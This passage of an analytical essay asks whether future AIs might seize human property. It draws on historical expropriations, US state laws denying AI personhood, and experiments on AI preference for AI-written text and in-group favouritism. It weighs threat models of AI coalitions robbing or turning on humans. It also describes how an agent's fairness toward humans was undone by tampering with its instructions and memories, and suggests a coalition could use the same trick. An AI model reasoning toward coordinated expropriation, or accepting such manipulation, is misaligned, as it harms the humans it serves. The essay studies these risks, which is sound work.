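White farmers in Zimbabwe seemed a similar target. They were a small, visible minority who owned much of the best land, and most Zimbabweans could be sure nobody would mistake them for white farmers. From 2000, occupiers with government support took over most of the country's roughly 4,500 large commercial farms. This time the economy collapsed. By 2008 it had shrunk by more than 40 per cent, and the tobacco crop, a major export, had fallen by about four-fifths.

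Part of the damage came from the loss of the farmers and would have happened even if no other owner had been afraid. Unlike the monks, the farmers ran their farms, and many of the people who replaced them had little capital or experience. Hundreds of thousands of black farmworkers lost their jobs. Banks that had accepted farm titles as security for loans could no longer sell the land to get their money back.

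The seizure also weakened the courts, which protected other owners too. The Supreme Court ruled against the way the government was taking the land, and in 2001 the government pushed the chief justice into early retirement. Because the courts could not protect white farmers from the government, other owners could not rely on them either. Wellhausen (2012), in *When Governments Break Contracts*, contrasts Zimbabwe, whose government faced no domestic penalty for nationalising British-owned farms, with Namibia, where the judiciary found the expropriation of German-owned farms illegal.

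After Zimbabwe's government seized farms, other people's property also became less safe. In 2005, the government demolished houses and market stalls in poor districts of the cities, and the United Nations estimated that 700,000 people lost their homes, their livelihoods or both. A 2008 law required larger foreign-owned companies to transfer 51 per cent of their shares to black Zimbabweans. The government had by then learned that it could ignore the objections of owners and judges, though the farm seizures did not make either measure inevitable.

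It is hard to say how much of the collapse the seizures caused. Zimbabwe also fought an expensive war in Congo, suffered from drought, and printed money until prices were doubling about once a day. Still, the case suggests that a seizure may not stay contained just because its victims are a clearly marked group. AIs could avoid the losses that came from driving out working farmers, because humans in 2100 would not be working. But AIs would be less protected from the effects of undermining their own courts.

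### War Communism

Assadi's main example of what happens without property rights, Bolshevik Russia from 1918 to 1921, is much more extreme. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned most private trade. On AXRP, he said industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

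Economic historians broadly agree about the scale of the fall in output. According to Alec Nove's history of the Soviet economy, output from large-scale industry fell by 79 per cent between 1913 and 1921, which is close to Assadi's figure. Nove puts the fall at 69 per cent for all industry, because small workshops did less badly, and at 40 per cent for farming. In 2011, Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison published new estimates of Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928. They found that the economy had held up better during the First World War than historians had thought, and had done correspondingly worse in the civil war that followed. By 1921, income per head was less than half its 1913 level.

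This timing supports Assadi's argument, since the worst of the collapse came while the Bolsheviks were confiscating property, not during the earlier fighting against Germany. But in those same years, armies in the civil war fought over the main coal and grain regions, foreign trade almost stopped, and a drought in 1921 led to a severe famine. Income recovered after the Bolsheviks replaced grain seizures with a fixed tax and allowed private trade again, but by then the civil war was also over. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the policy from those of the war.

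If officials take whatever grain a peasant family does not need for itself, the family has little reason to sow more than it will eat. Factory owners, shopkeepers and landlords had also lost their property, so almost nobody in Russia was an unaffected observer of these seizures.

War Communism therefore shows how much damage general insecurity of property can do, but not how likely a seizure from one group is to cause it. The scale of the damage still matters, because a big enough disaster can deter AIs from expropriating humans even if they think it unlikely. Suppose a collapse on the Russian scale would halve the value of everything AIs own. If humans hold 5 per cent of all property, a 10 per cent chance of causing such a collapse cancels the gain from taking their share, and if they hold 1 per cent, a 2 per cent chance is enough.

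### Russia's frozen reserves

A century later, the Russian state was the owner at risk, and this time officials argued openly about the precedent that seizing its assets would set. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. About €210 billion of that was in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments worldwide. Russia still owned the assets but could not use them. European leaders spent the next few years arguing over whether to give them to Ukraine.

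Opponents of confiscating Russia's frozen assets made nearly the same argument about precedent. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned in 2024 that moving from freezing the assets to confiscating them could break the international order that Europe wanted Russia to respect. Officials also worried that other governments would stop keeping their savings in euros. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European government bonds if the G7 confiscated the assets. The Saudi finance ministry denied making threats.

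Supporters replied that the case was exceptional because Russia had started a war of aggression, and that governments with no plans to invade their neighbours had nothing to fear. This argument distinguishes owners by their conduct, whereas expropriating humans but not AIs would distinguish them by the kind of being they are. A government can rely on good behaviour to protect its property, but only if it trusts Western governments not to change what counts as bad behaviour.

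The Europeans then looked for ways to use the money without confiscating it. In 2024, they began to take the profits Euroclear made by investing Russia's idle cash, arguing that these had never belonged to Russia. The G7 used such profits to back $50 billion in loans to Ukraine. In the autumn of 2025, the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine the cash itself. Russia would nominally keep its claim to the money, and Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations.

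Euroclear warned that investors abroad would see using the frozen Russian assets to fund Ukraine as confiscation, and that European governments would have to pay more to borrow. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, demanded that the other countries share the legal and financial risks. The European Central Bank refused to guarantee emergency funding for Euroclear. On 12 December 2025, EU governments agreed to keep the assets frozen indefinitely, so they no longer had to renew the freeze every six months. A week later, their leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets instead, but reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay it.

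Governments that badly wanted this money and could have taken it left the principal alone in 2025, at least partly because they feared what other owners would conclude. But they were also cautious because Russia could seize European companies' property in return, and because Belgium might have owed Russia enormous damages if a court had later ruled against the plan. Humans with no power and no court on their side could not threaten AIs with retaliation or damages.

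The freeze had already given other governments a reason to move their reserves, and some seem to have done so. According to the World Gold Council, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. Gold in a country's own vaults is hard for foreigners to freeze. However, the biggest buyer in 2024 was Poland, which had no reason to fear European sanctions, and the euro's share of the world's currency reserves stayed close to 20 per cent. Most owners hedged a little but kept their reserves in place. They might have reacted more strongly to outright confiscation than they did to a freeze.

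### What separates these cases, and would it hold for AIs?

Seizures did the most damage where other people depended on the victims' work, and where other owners saw no clear distinction that would protect their own property.

| Case | Did others need the victims' work? | Could other owners see that they were not the target? | What other owners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | Hardly | Yes, in the 1540s | Bought the land |
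| Foreign companies | Yes | Yes, by nationality | Kept investing, except for the victims' compatriots |
| Zimbabwe's farms | Yes | At first, but less and less | Lost loans and jobs, then some of their own property |
| War Communism | Yes | No, it took from nearly everyone | Stopped producing for sale |
| Russia's reserves | No | Only if they trusted the "exceptional case" answer | Bought gold but mostly kept their euros |

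The humans of 2100 look like the monks on both counts, since they would do no work that AIs needed and every AI would know that it was not human. The English case also suggests that AIs could take more without making their own property less secure if they acted through the law. Parliament took the monasteries by statute, paid pensions and left the courts to enforce the buyers' new titles, whereas Zimbabwe's government had to override its own judges. The sudden, violent seizure that Assadi has in mind would be more like Zimbabwe's.

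Henry VIII was also stronger than any of his buyers, so their new titles were safe as long as the Crown stood behind them. A coalition of AIs might not be able to offer that security. In a world of many AIs with nobody above them, those that seized the property would have to guarantee one another's shares. Governments are in that position when they hold reserves in one another's currencies, since no world state can protect them. Of all these cases, the argument over Russia's reserves is the closest to the AIs' situation in this respect, and the fear of precedent had some visible effect there. But Russia was a nuclear power with many ways to retaliate, and the humans of 2100 might have none.

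The historical record is also a biased sample. Rulers avoid robbing groups when they expect it to backfire, so the record probably overrepresents seizures that were safe for the ruler. Databases of expropriations don't include, for example, the fact that the other forty-nine states haven't robbed Alaska. There is an opposite bias too, because a quiet seizure from a poor minority attracts much less attention than the ruin of a whole country.

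The long-term security of property may matter more to AIs than it did to people. Most of the squires who bought monastic land died before the state began penalizing their Catholic descendants, so they had little selfish reason to care. An AI might still own its share of the seized human property centuries later, after many new generations of AIs had arrived. It would have to consider whether owners like itself would remain safe from expropriation for as long as it meant to keep that property.

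## How sharp is the line between human and AI owners today, and what would change it?

When rulers seized one group's property, other owners tended to stay calm if they could see they were not the target. Both sides of the AI debate accept that a clear line between humans and AIs would make it easier to rob humans without also robbing AIs. How clear that line will be in 2100 depends partly on choices lawmakers and AI companies are making now.

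### The line in law

AIs cannot legally own property today. A program can move money out of a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, but the money belongs to the person or company that runs the program. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons", but the EU never did. Owners do not have to be human, though, since companies hold land, sign contracts and sue.

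Several American states want to ensure that AIs never get the same treatment. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Kentucky may join them, since a state representative announced a bill there in September, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

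| State | Progress of the law |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
| Tennessee | Legislature passed a bill by April 2026 |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Representative announced a bill in September 2026 |

The Tennessee entry comes from JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Regulatory Review still listed the Tennessee bill as pending in June.

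Most of these laws are short. Idaho's denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" in a single sentence. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) is a more detailed bill that declares AI systems nonsentient and bars them from legal personhood. According to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025), the bill would also forbid people to marry an AI or appoint one to a management role. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* adds that the bill would deny AIs legal rights as property owners.

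The Ohio bill's definition of AI starts with any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning, which could well cover a digital copy of a human mind. Becoming such a copy is one of the few ways a human might one day cross the line between humans and AIs, and under this bill anyone who did so might lose the right to own anything.

The politicians behind these laws have concerns other than robbery by AIs. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, who said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions. Kentucky's bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. Marriage to AIs and evasion of liability are both reasonable worries, but a state could address them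 without deciding whether any future AI may own property.

The Regulatory Review argues that such laws are premature and close the question permanently, though legislatures can repeal them. While the laws stand, only humans and organisations that humans control can be owners, and the precedent argument does not apply to AIs that own nothing.

### Models prefer text that models wrote

A legal distinction between human and AI owners does not necessarily matter to AIs. Researchers have begun to test whether language models treat humans and AIs differently without being told to.

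Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own descriptions of the same items. The same models then chose between options that differed only in who had written the description, for instance by recommending one of two products to buy. They saw every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Thirteen research assistants, about six for each kind of item, made similar choices without knowing which descriptions were written by humans.

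| Item | AI author | Models chose the AI text | People chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The AI descriptions might have been better, so Laurito and colleagues counted as bias only the amount by which models liked AI text more than people did. That gap was very large for products, moderate for papers, and nonexistent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Its exact size is uncertain because there were so few human judges.

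The models also could not be certain who had written each text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the texts were unlabelled, so the models might have been responding to something other than AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accepted that the models might just like a characteristic AI style, but argued that people who write differently lose out either way.

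If style is the cause, humans can easily get around it. Someone selling a bicycle can ask a model to write the advertisement, and the buyer's model will treat it like any other AI text. Laurito and colleagues worry that people will have to pay for access to a good model, which they call a "gate tax". But a coalition that wanted to single out humans would have little use for a marker that anyone can fake by buying a subscription.

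It also matters whether models favour AI writing in general or only their own. A general preference would put all AIs on one side and humans on the other, as the outgroup reply assumes. If each model mainly favoured itself, AIs would have more reason to worry about one another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the original experiment. Models chose their own text over the human one only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of each author and the habits of each judge would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. The data would probably have revealed a self-preference of five points, but could not rule out one of two or three. All five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

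Other experiments have found models favouring their own work. Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 study in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Their preference for the model-written passage was about 15 points stronger when they had written it themselves than when another model had. But it was almost as strong when the writer was another model from the same family, and a model's own passage is likely to match the answer it would have given without any passage.

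*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines whether models that screen job applicants favour text resembling their own. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or by other models, even when the quality of the content was the same. The bias was especially strong against human-written résumés, at 68 to 88 per cent across the main models. So there is already some sign of a line between families of AIs as well as between AIs and humans, though no model was asked to take anything from anyone.

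### Agents that are fair to humans they believe in

Writing style only hints at who the author is. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) told AI agents directly which group everyone belonged to. They borrowed a classic social psychology experiment in which people put into groups at random favour their own group, even though the grouping is meaningless.

Sixty-four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, played students in Group A or Group B. Each agent repeatedly divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 treated both students equally. When the two students came from different groups, option 1 was the best for the agent's own group and the worst for the other. In one version, it gave 19 points to the student from the agent's group and took 14 from the other student. The agents never gained or lost anything from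 their own choices.

The agents stayed close to option 7 when both students came from the same group, but their average choice fell to between 2.8 and 4.7 when the students came from different groups. The average depended on how much one student lost for each gain to the other. The agents favoured their own group most when this hurt the other group least. One agent that picked option 1 said it wanted to support its own group member. The favouritism also grew over repeated rounds.

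The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the bias disappeared. The average choice was between 6.7 and 7.0, about the same as when both students came from one group. GPT-4o mini seems to have learned a norm of treating humans fairly that it does not apply to other AIs.

That norm was fragile. The favouritism came back when the researchers tampered with the agents' instructions and memories to suggest that the "humans" were simulated. In the strongest version of this test, the average choice fell to between 2.2 and 6.0. A simple filter that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' memories brought it back to about 6.7 or above.

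This experiment gives the outgroup reply less support than its title suggests. The agents turned against other AIs because of a meaningless letter, but they were fair to humans whom they believed to be real. If future AIs behaved the same way, they would be a greater threat to one another than to humans. However, it is worrying that the agents changed their minds so easily about who was human. A coalition that wanted to seize human property might get around a norm against harming people by persuading AIs that the norm did not cover the owners, for instance by claiming that a trust fund with human beneficiaries was just software.

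Training probably has a lot to do with both the favouritism and the norm. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text praised "us" and criticised "them". Only some of the models trained further to follow instructions or please users did so. AIs seem to learn from human writing to divide the world into groups, and developers can partly train this habit out of them.

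AIs may also pick up particular human divisions. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said he thought Claude, Anthropic's model, was probably more hostile to China than was safe. AIs that inherited such loyalties might side with American or Chinese humans against the other country's AIs. That would make AIs less likely to unite against humans, but it would make a war between mixed blocs of humans and AIs more likely. Assadi also did not rule out "AI nationalist" ideologies.

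### What tests of today's models leave open

The models in these experiments owned nothing, so a model that recommended a kettle for its well-written description had no savings to protect and no reason to fear that other buyers would expropriate it next. The experiments therefore measured taste and fairness, whereas the dispute is about what self-interested owners would expect of one another. A model could dislike human prose and still respect human property because it feared the consequences of taking it, or be fond of people and still join a seizure because it was sure everyone else would.

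None of these studies asked models what they expected other AIs to do. A focal point depends more on those expectations than on the models' own preferences.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even when it came out in 2024. The results might be quite different for models that remember past dealings and work on their own for days.

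Models also differ from one another. Assadi said that Claude clearly loves humans, somewhat as people love dogs, and he expected early AIs in general to be like that. Filan answered that this was poor evidence about Grok or Gemini. Assadi agreed the point was fair for future AIs, but thought Claude at least showed that developers know how to make an AI that loves people. We can learn little from an experiment on any one model about a world with many kinds of AI, where those fondest of humans may not have the most power.

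### Mixing humans and AIs

If a clear line is dangerous, humans could try to blur it. Katja Grace recommends a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one set of laws. She also thinks friendships and small trades between humans and robots would help, because they would make it harder to guess who would side with whom. The new state laws do the opposite by writing the distinction into law before any AI owns anything.

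Businesses are already mixing human and AI workers, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes thousands of firms gradually becoming hybrids of the two. Assadi likewise thinks expropriation is less likely if many different AIs develop gradually inside mixed organisations than if human society suddenly meets a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs. Spreading AI widely would therefore share its benefits and also leave fewer AIs whose only allies were other AIs.

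Hybrid firms blur the line between humans and AIs only while humans work in them. In the world of 2100, a firm that once employed both might have an all-AI staff and mostly human shareholders. The line between humans and AIs would then closely match the one between the people who collect the dividends and the workers who earn them, a division that has long caused resentment. The match would be even closer if the law stopped AIs from buying shares. To keep such a firm mixed, AIs would have to be among its owners.

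Variety among owners can also leave each small group without allies, as has happened in foreign investment. Humans with brain implants, digital copies of people, and robots with human guardians might each be easier to rob than one large human bloc. Grace's advice works best if the different kinds of owner depend on one another, for instance by lending to the same companies.

### Giving AIs something to lose

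Assadi would go further and give property rights to AIs with lasting goals, which could then refuse work and demand wages. He argues that if humans deny rights to all AIs, they give every AI the same grievance and enemy, which makes "AIs against humans" the obvious way to divide the world.

His evidence comes from slave revolts, which have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In the Third Servile War, the revolt led by Spartacus, slaves crucified captured Roman citizens. In 1804, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the first ruler of independent Haiti, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

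Haiti's constitution of 1805 is an even closer parallel, because people who had been property used it to bar white men, including their former owners, from owning property in the country. It made exceptions for Germans and Poles who had become citizens, many of whom had deserted the French army. A few humans might similarly keep their property after an AI revolt if they had sided with the AIs in time.

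Revolts are weak evidence about AIs that do not suffer or resent their position. But Assadi's point about the dividing line does not depend on anger. If the law treats all AIs one way and all humans another, even AIs that feel no anger can easily guess who will side with them.

He also claims that rights would encourage companies to make AIs well disposed to people. An AI that could keep its wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to, so companies would profit only from AIs that wanted to repay them. Filan replied that the danger of a revolt already gives companies a reason to make AIs safe. Assadi answered that a company bears only a small part of that danger. He recalled that when Virginia's legislature debated abolishing slavery after Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, somebody compared owning slaves to running a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the farmer but also puts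 the neighbours at risk.

This incentive may be strong enough to stop some companies from building AIs at all. Filan asked whether rights of this kind were secretly a proposal to pause AI. Assadi did not think a company could treat the cost of training as a signing bonus for a new worker, because training costs roughly as much as running a model for its whole life, and he doubted that any employer had ever paid half of someone's total earnings as a signing bonus. He described his proposal as a pause that takes effect only if it is hard to make AIs that willingly share their income.

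Filan also asked how likely Assadi thought a catastrophe such as extinction or human slavery would be. Assadi said 5 to 10 per cent if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He was plainly guessing and revised the figure as he spoke. He thought much of the remaining risk came from a sudden leap by one AI or a tightly coordinated group, which rights would do little to prevent. To address that risk, he suggested making companies pay heavy damages if they come close to causing a catastrophe.

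By his numbers, rights might remove about half of the danger, but that proportion depends on how unlikely he thinks a sudden leap is. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe from a sudden leap at 40 per cent and agrees that withholding rights adds about 8 per cent in other scenarios, rights would reduce their estimate of the total risk only from about 45 to 40 per cent.

### Trade, taxes and what humans still have to offer

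Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AIs similar rights for a different reason. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling or destroying the other. These rights would let the two sides make many small deals that benefit both, so an AI that attacked would give up all its future deals.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much humans have to sell. Suppose an AI could seize human property worth 10 to it, and values a permanent income of 1 a year at 20 today. If trade with humans brings it 1 a year, it does better to keep trading, but if trade brings only 0.3 a year, that income is worth 6 and it does better to attack. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether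 humans can keep an absolute or comparative advantage over AIs in making some things. The reply also mentioned "cost disease", the tendency of people to spend a growing share of their income on services whose productivity has grown little. If AIs wanted something that only humans could provide, such as human company or judgement, its price might rise as everything else became cheap.

So this argument, unlike Assadi's, protects humans mainly while they are still useful. But the two sets of proposed laws are nearly the same, and a government could adopt them without deciding which argument is right.

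Patel notes that humans currently own nearly everything AIs need. AI-run firms could in theory build a new civilisation in the desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing car factories and power from humans. An AI that operated outside human law would therefore lose out to AIs that accepted it, as long as the law was not too burdensome. He thinks relying on making every future AI love humanity is naive, just as it would be naive for Peru to base a deal with China on getting every Chinese leader to love Peru.

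He expects the relationship to resemble the one between American workers and pensioners. He estimates that someone earning over $100,000 a year gives about a fifth of it to old people. Few would voluntarily give that much to a millionaire retiree in Illinois, but paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. If the tax rate were 99 per cent, or if they were banned from working, many would leave. He thinks AIs would behave similarly, and that countries with harsh rules would drive AI-led growth to places with low taxes and no safeguards.

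But if countries competed for AIs by offering lower taxes, the share that went to humans could fall steadily without anybody seizing anything. American pensioners can also defend their share by voting. A reader commenting on Patel's post objected that few if any groups have kept political power after losing all their economic power, and mentioned the European aristocracy. Governments today need human workers, and they may pay less attention to human voters once they can raise all their money from AIs.

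### Wealth before anyone knows what AIs want

The main argument against giving AIs property is that it would make them powerful before humans knew the AIs' goals. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth and their holdings grow by 30 per cent a year, while human holdings grow by 5 per cent. Within 22 years, AIs would own more than humans. They could use that wealth to buy computers, land and political influence, and developers might discover only afterwards that they had misjudged those goals.

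Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually whatever humans do, but AIs could not save wages that the law forbids them to earn. They might still gain control of property they manage for humans, such as factories, power stations and investment funds. An AI that runs a power station for human shareholders could be as dangerous as one that owns it, and it would have no property of its own at stake. A ban on AI ownership therefore keeps AIs weak only if humans also limit what AIs run. The Ohio bill would do some of this by keeping AIs out of management, but companies elsewhere would face great pressure to hand decisions to AIs.

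Humans would also find it hard to end an experiment with AI property if it went badly. Cancelling savings that AIs already held would itself be an expropriation, and humans would have set the precedent of taking property from a clearly marked group. Humans could keep more options open by limiting the rights from the start, for instance by capping an AI's wealth or letting it hold only non-voting shares. AIs would have agreed to those limits when they accepted the property. But an AI with little to lose would have less reason to defend the property system.

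A government would also have to decide who counts as an owner. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers the problem of telling one AI from another. If a company runs a million copies of a model, the law could treat them as one owner, a million owners, or something in between. To prevent fraud, officials would probably want a register of AI owners. The register would make the line between human and AI owners official and visible to anyone, even though the rights were meant to blur it.

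The line between human and AI owners would be harder to see if AIs owned property through ordinary companies, because the records would show only company names, whether the owners were humans, AIs or both. A coalition that wanted to rob humans would first have to find out who owned each company. But tax inspectors and police would have the same trouble, and governments have spent years trying to make companies reveal their real owners for that reason.

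Even a well-designed shared law lasts only as long as those with power want to keep it. Oklahoma's House approved a bill denying personhood to every AI, however capable, in a single vote. An assembly that answered to AIs could pass a similar bill denying personhood to humans.

Assadi's proposal covers wages and property but not votes, so humans might keep control of the legislature. AIs would then need force, bribery or persuasion to change the law, all of which are riskier than outvoting humans. But AIs would own most of the economy and pay most of the taxes, with no say in how the government spent them. Denying AIs the vote would give them the same kind of grievance that Assadi wants to remove, while humans were asking them to respect human property.
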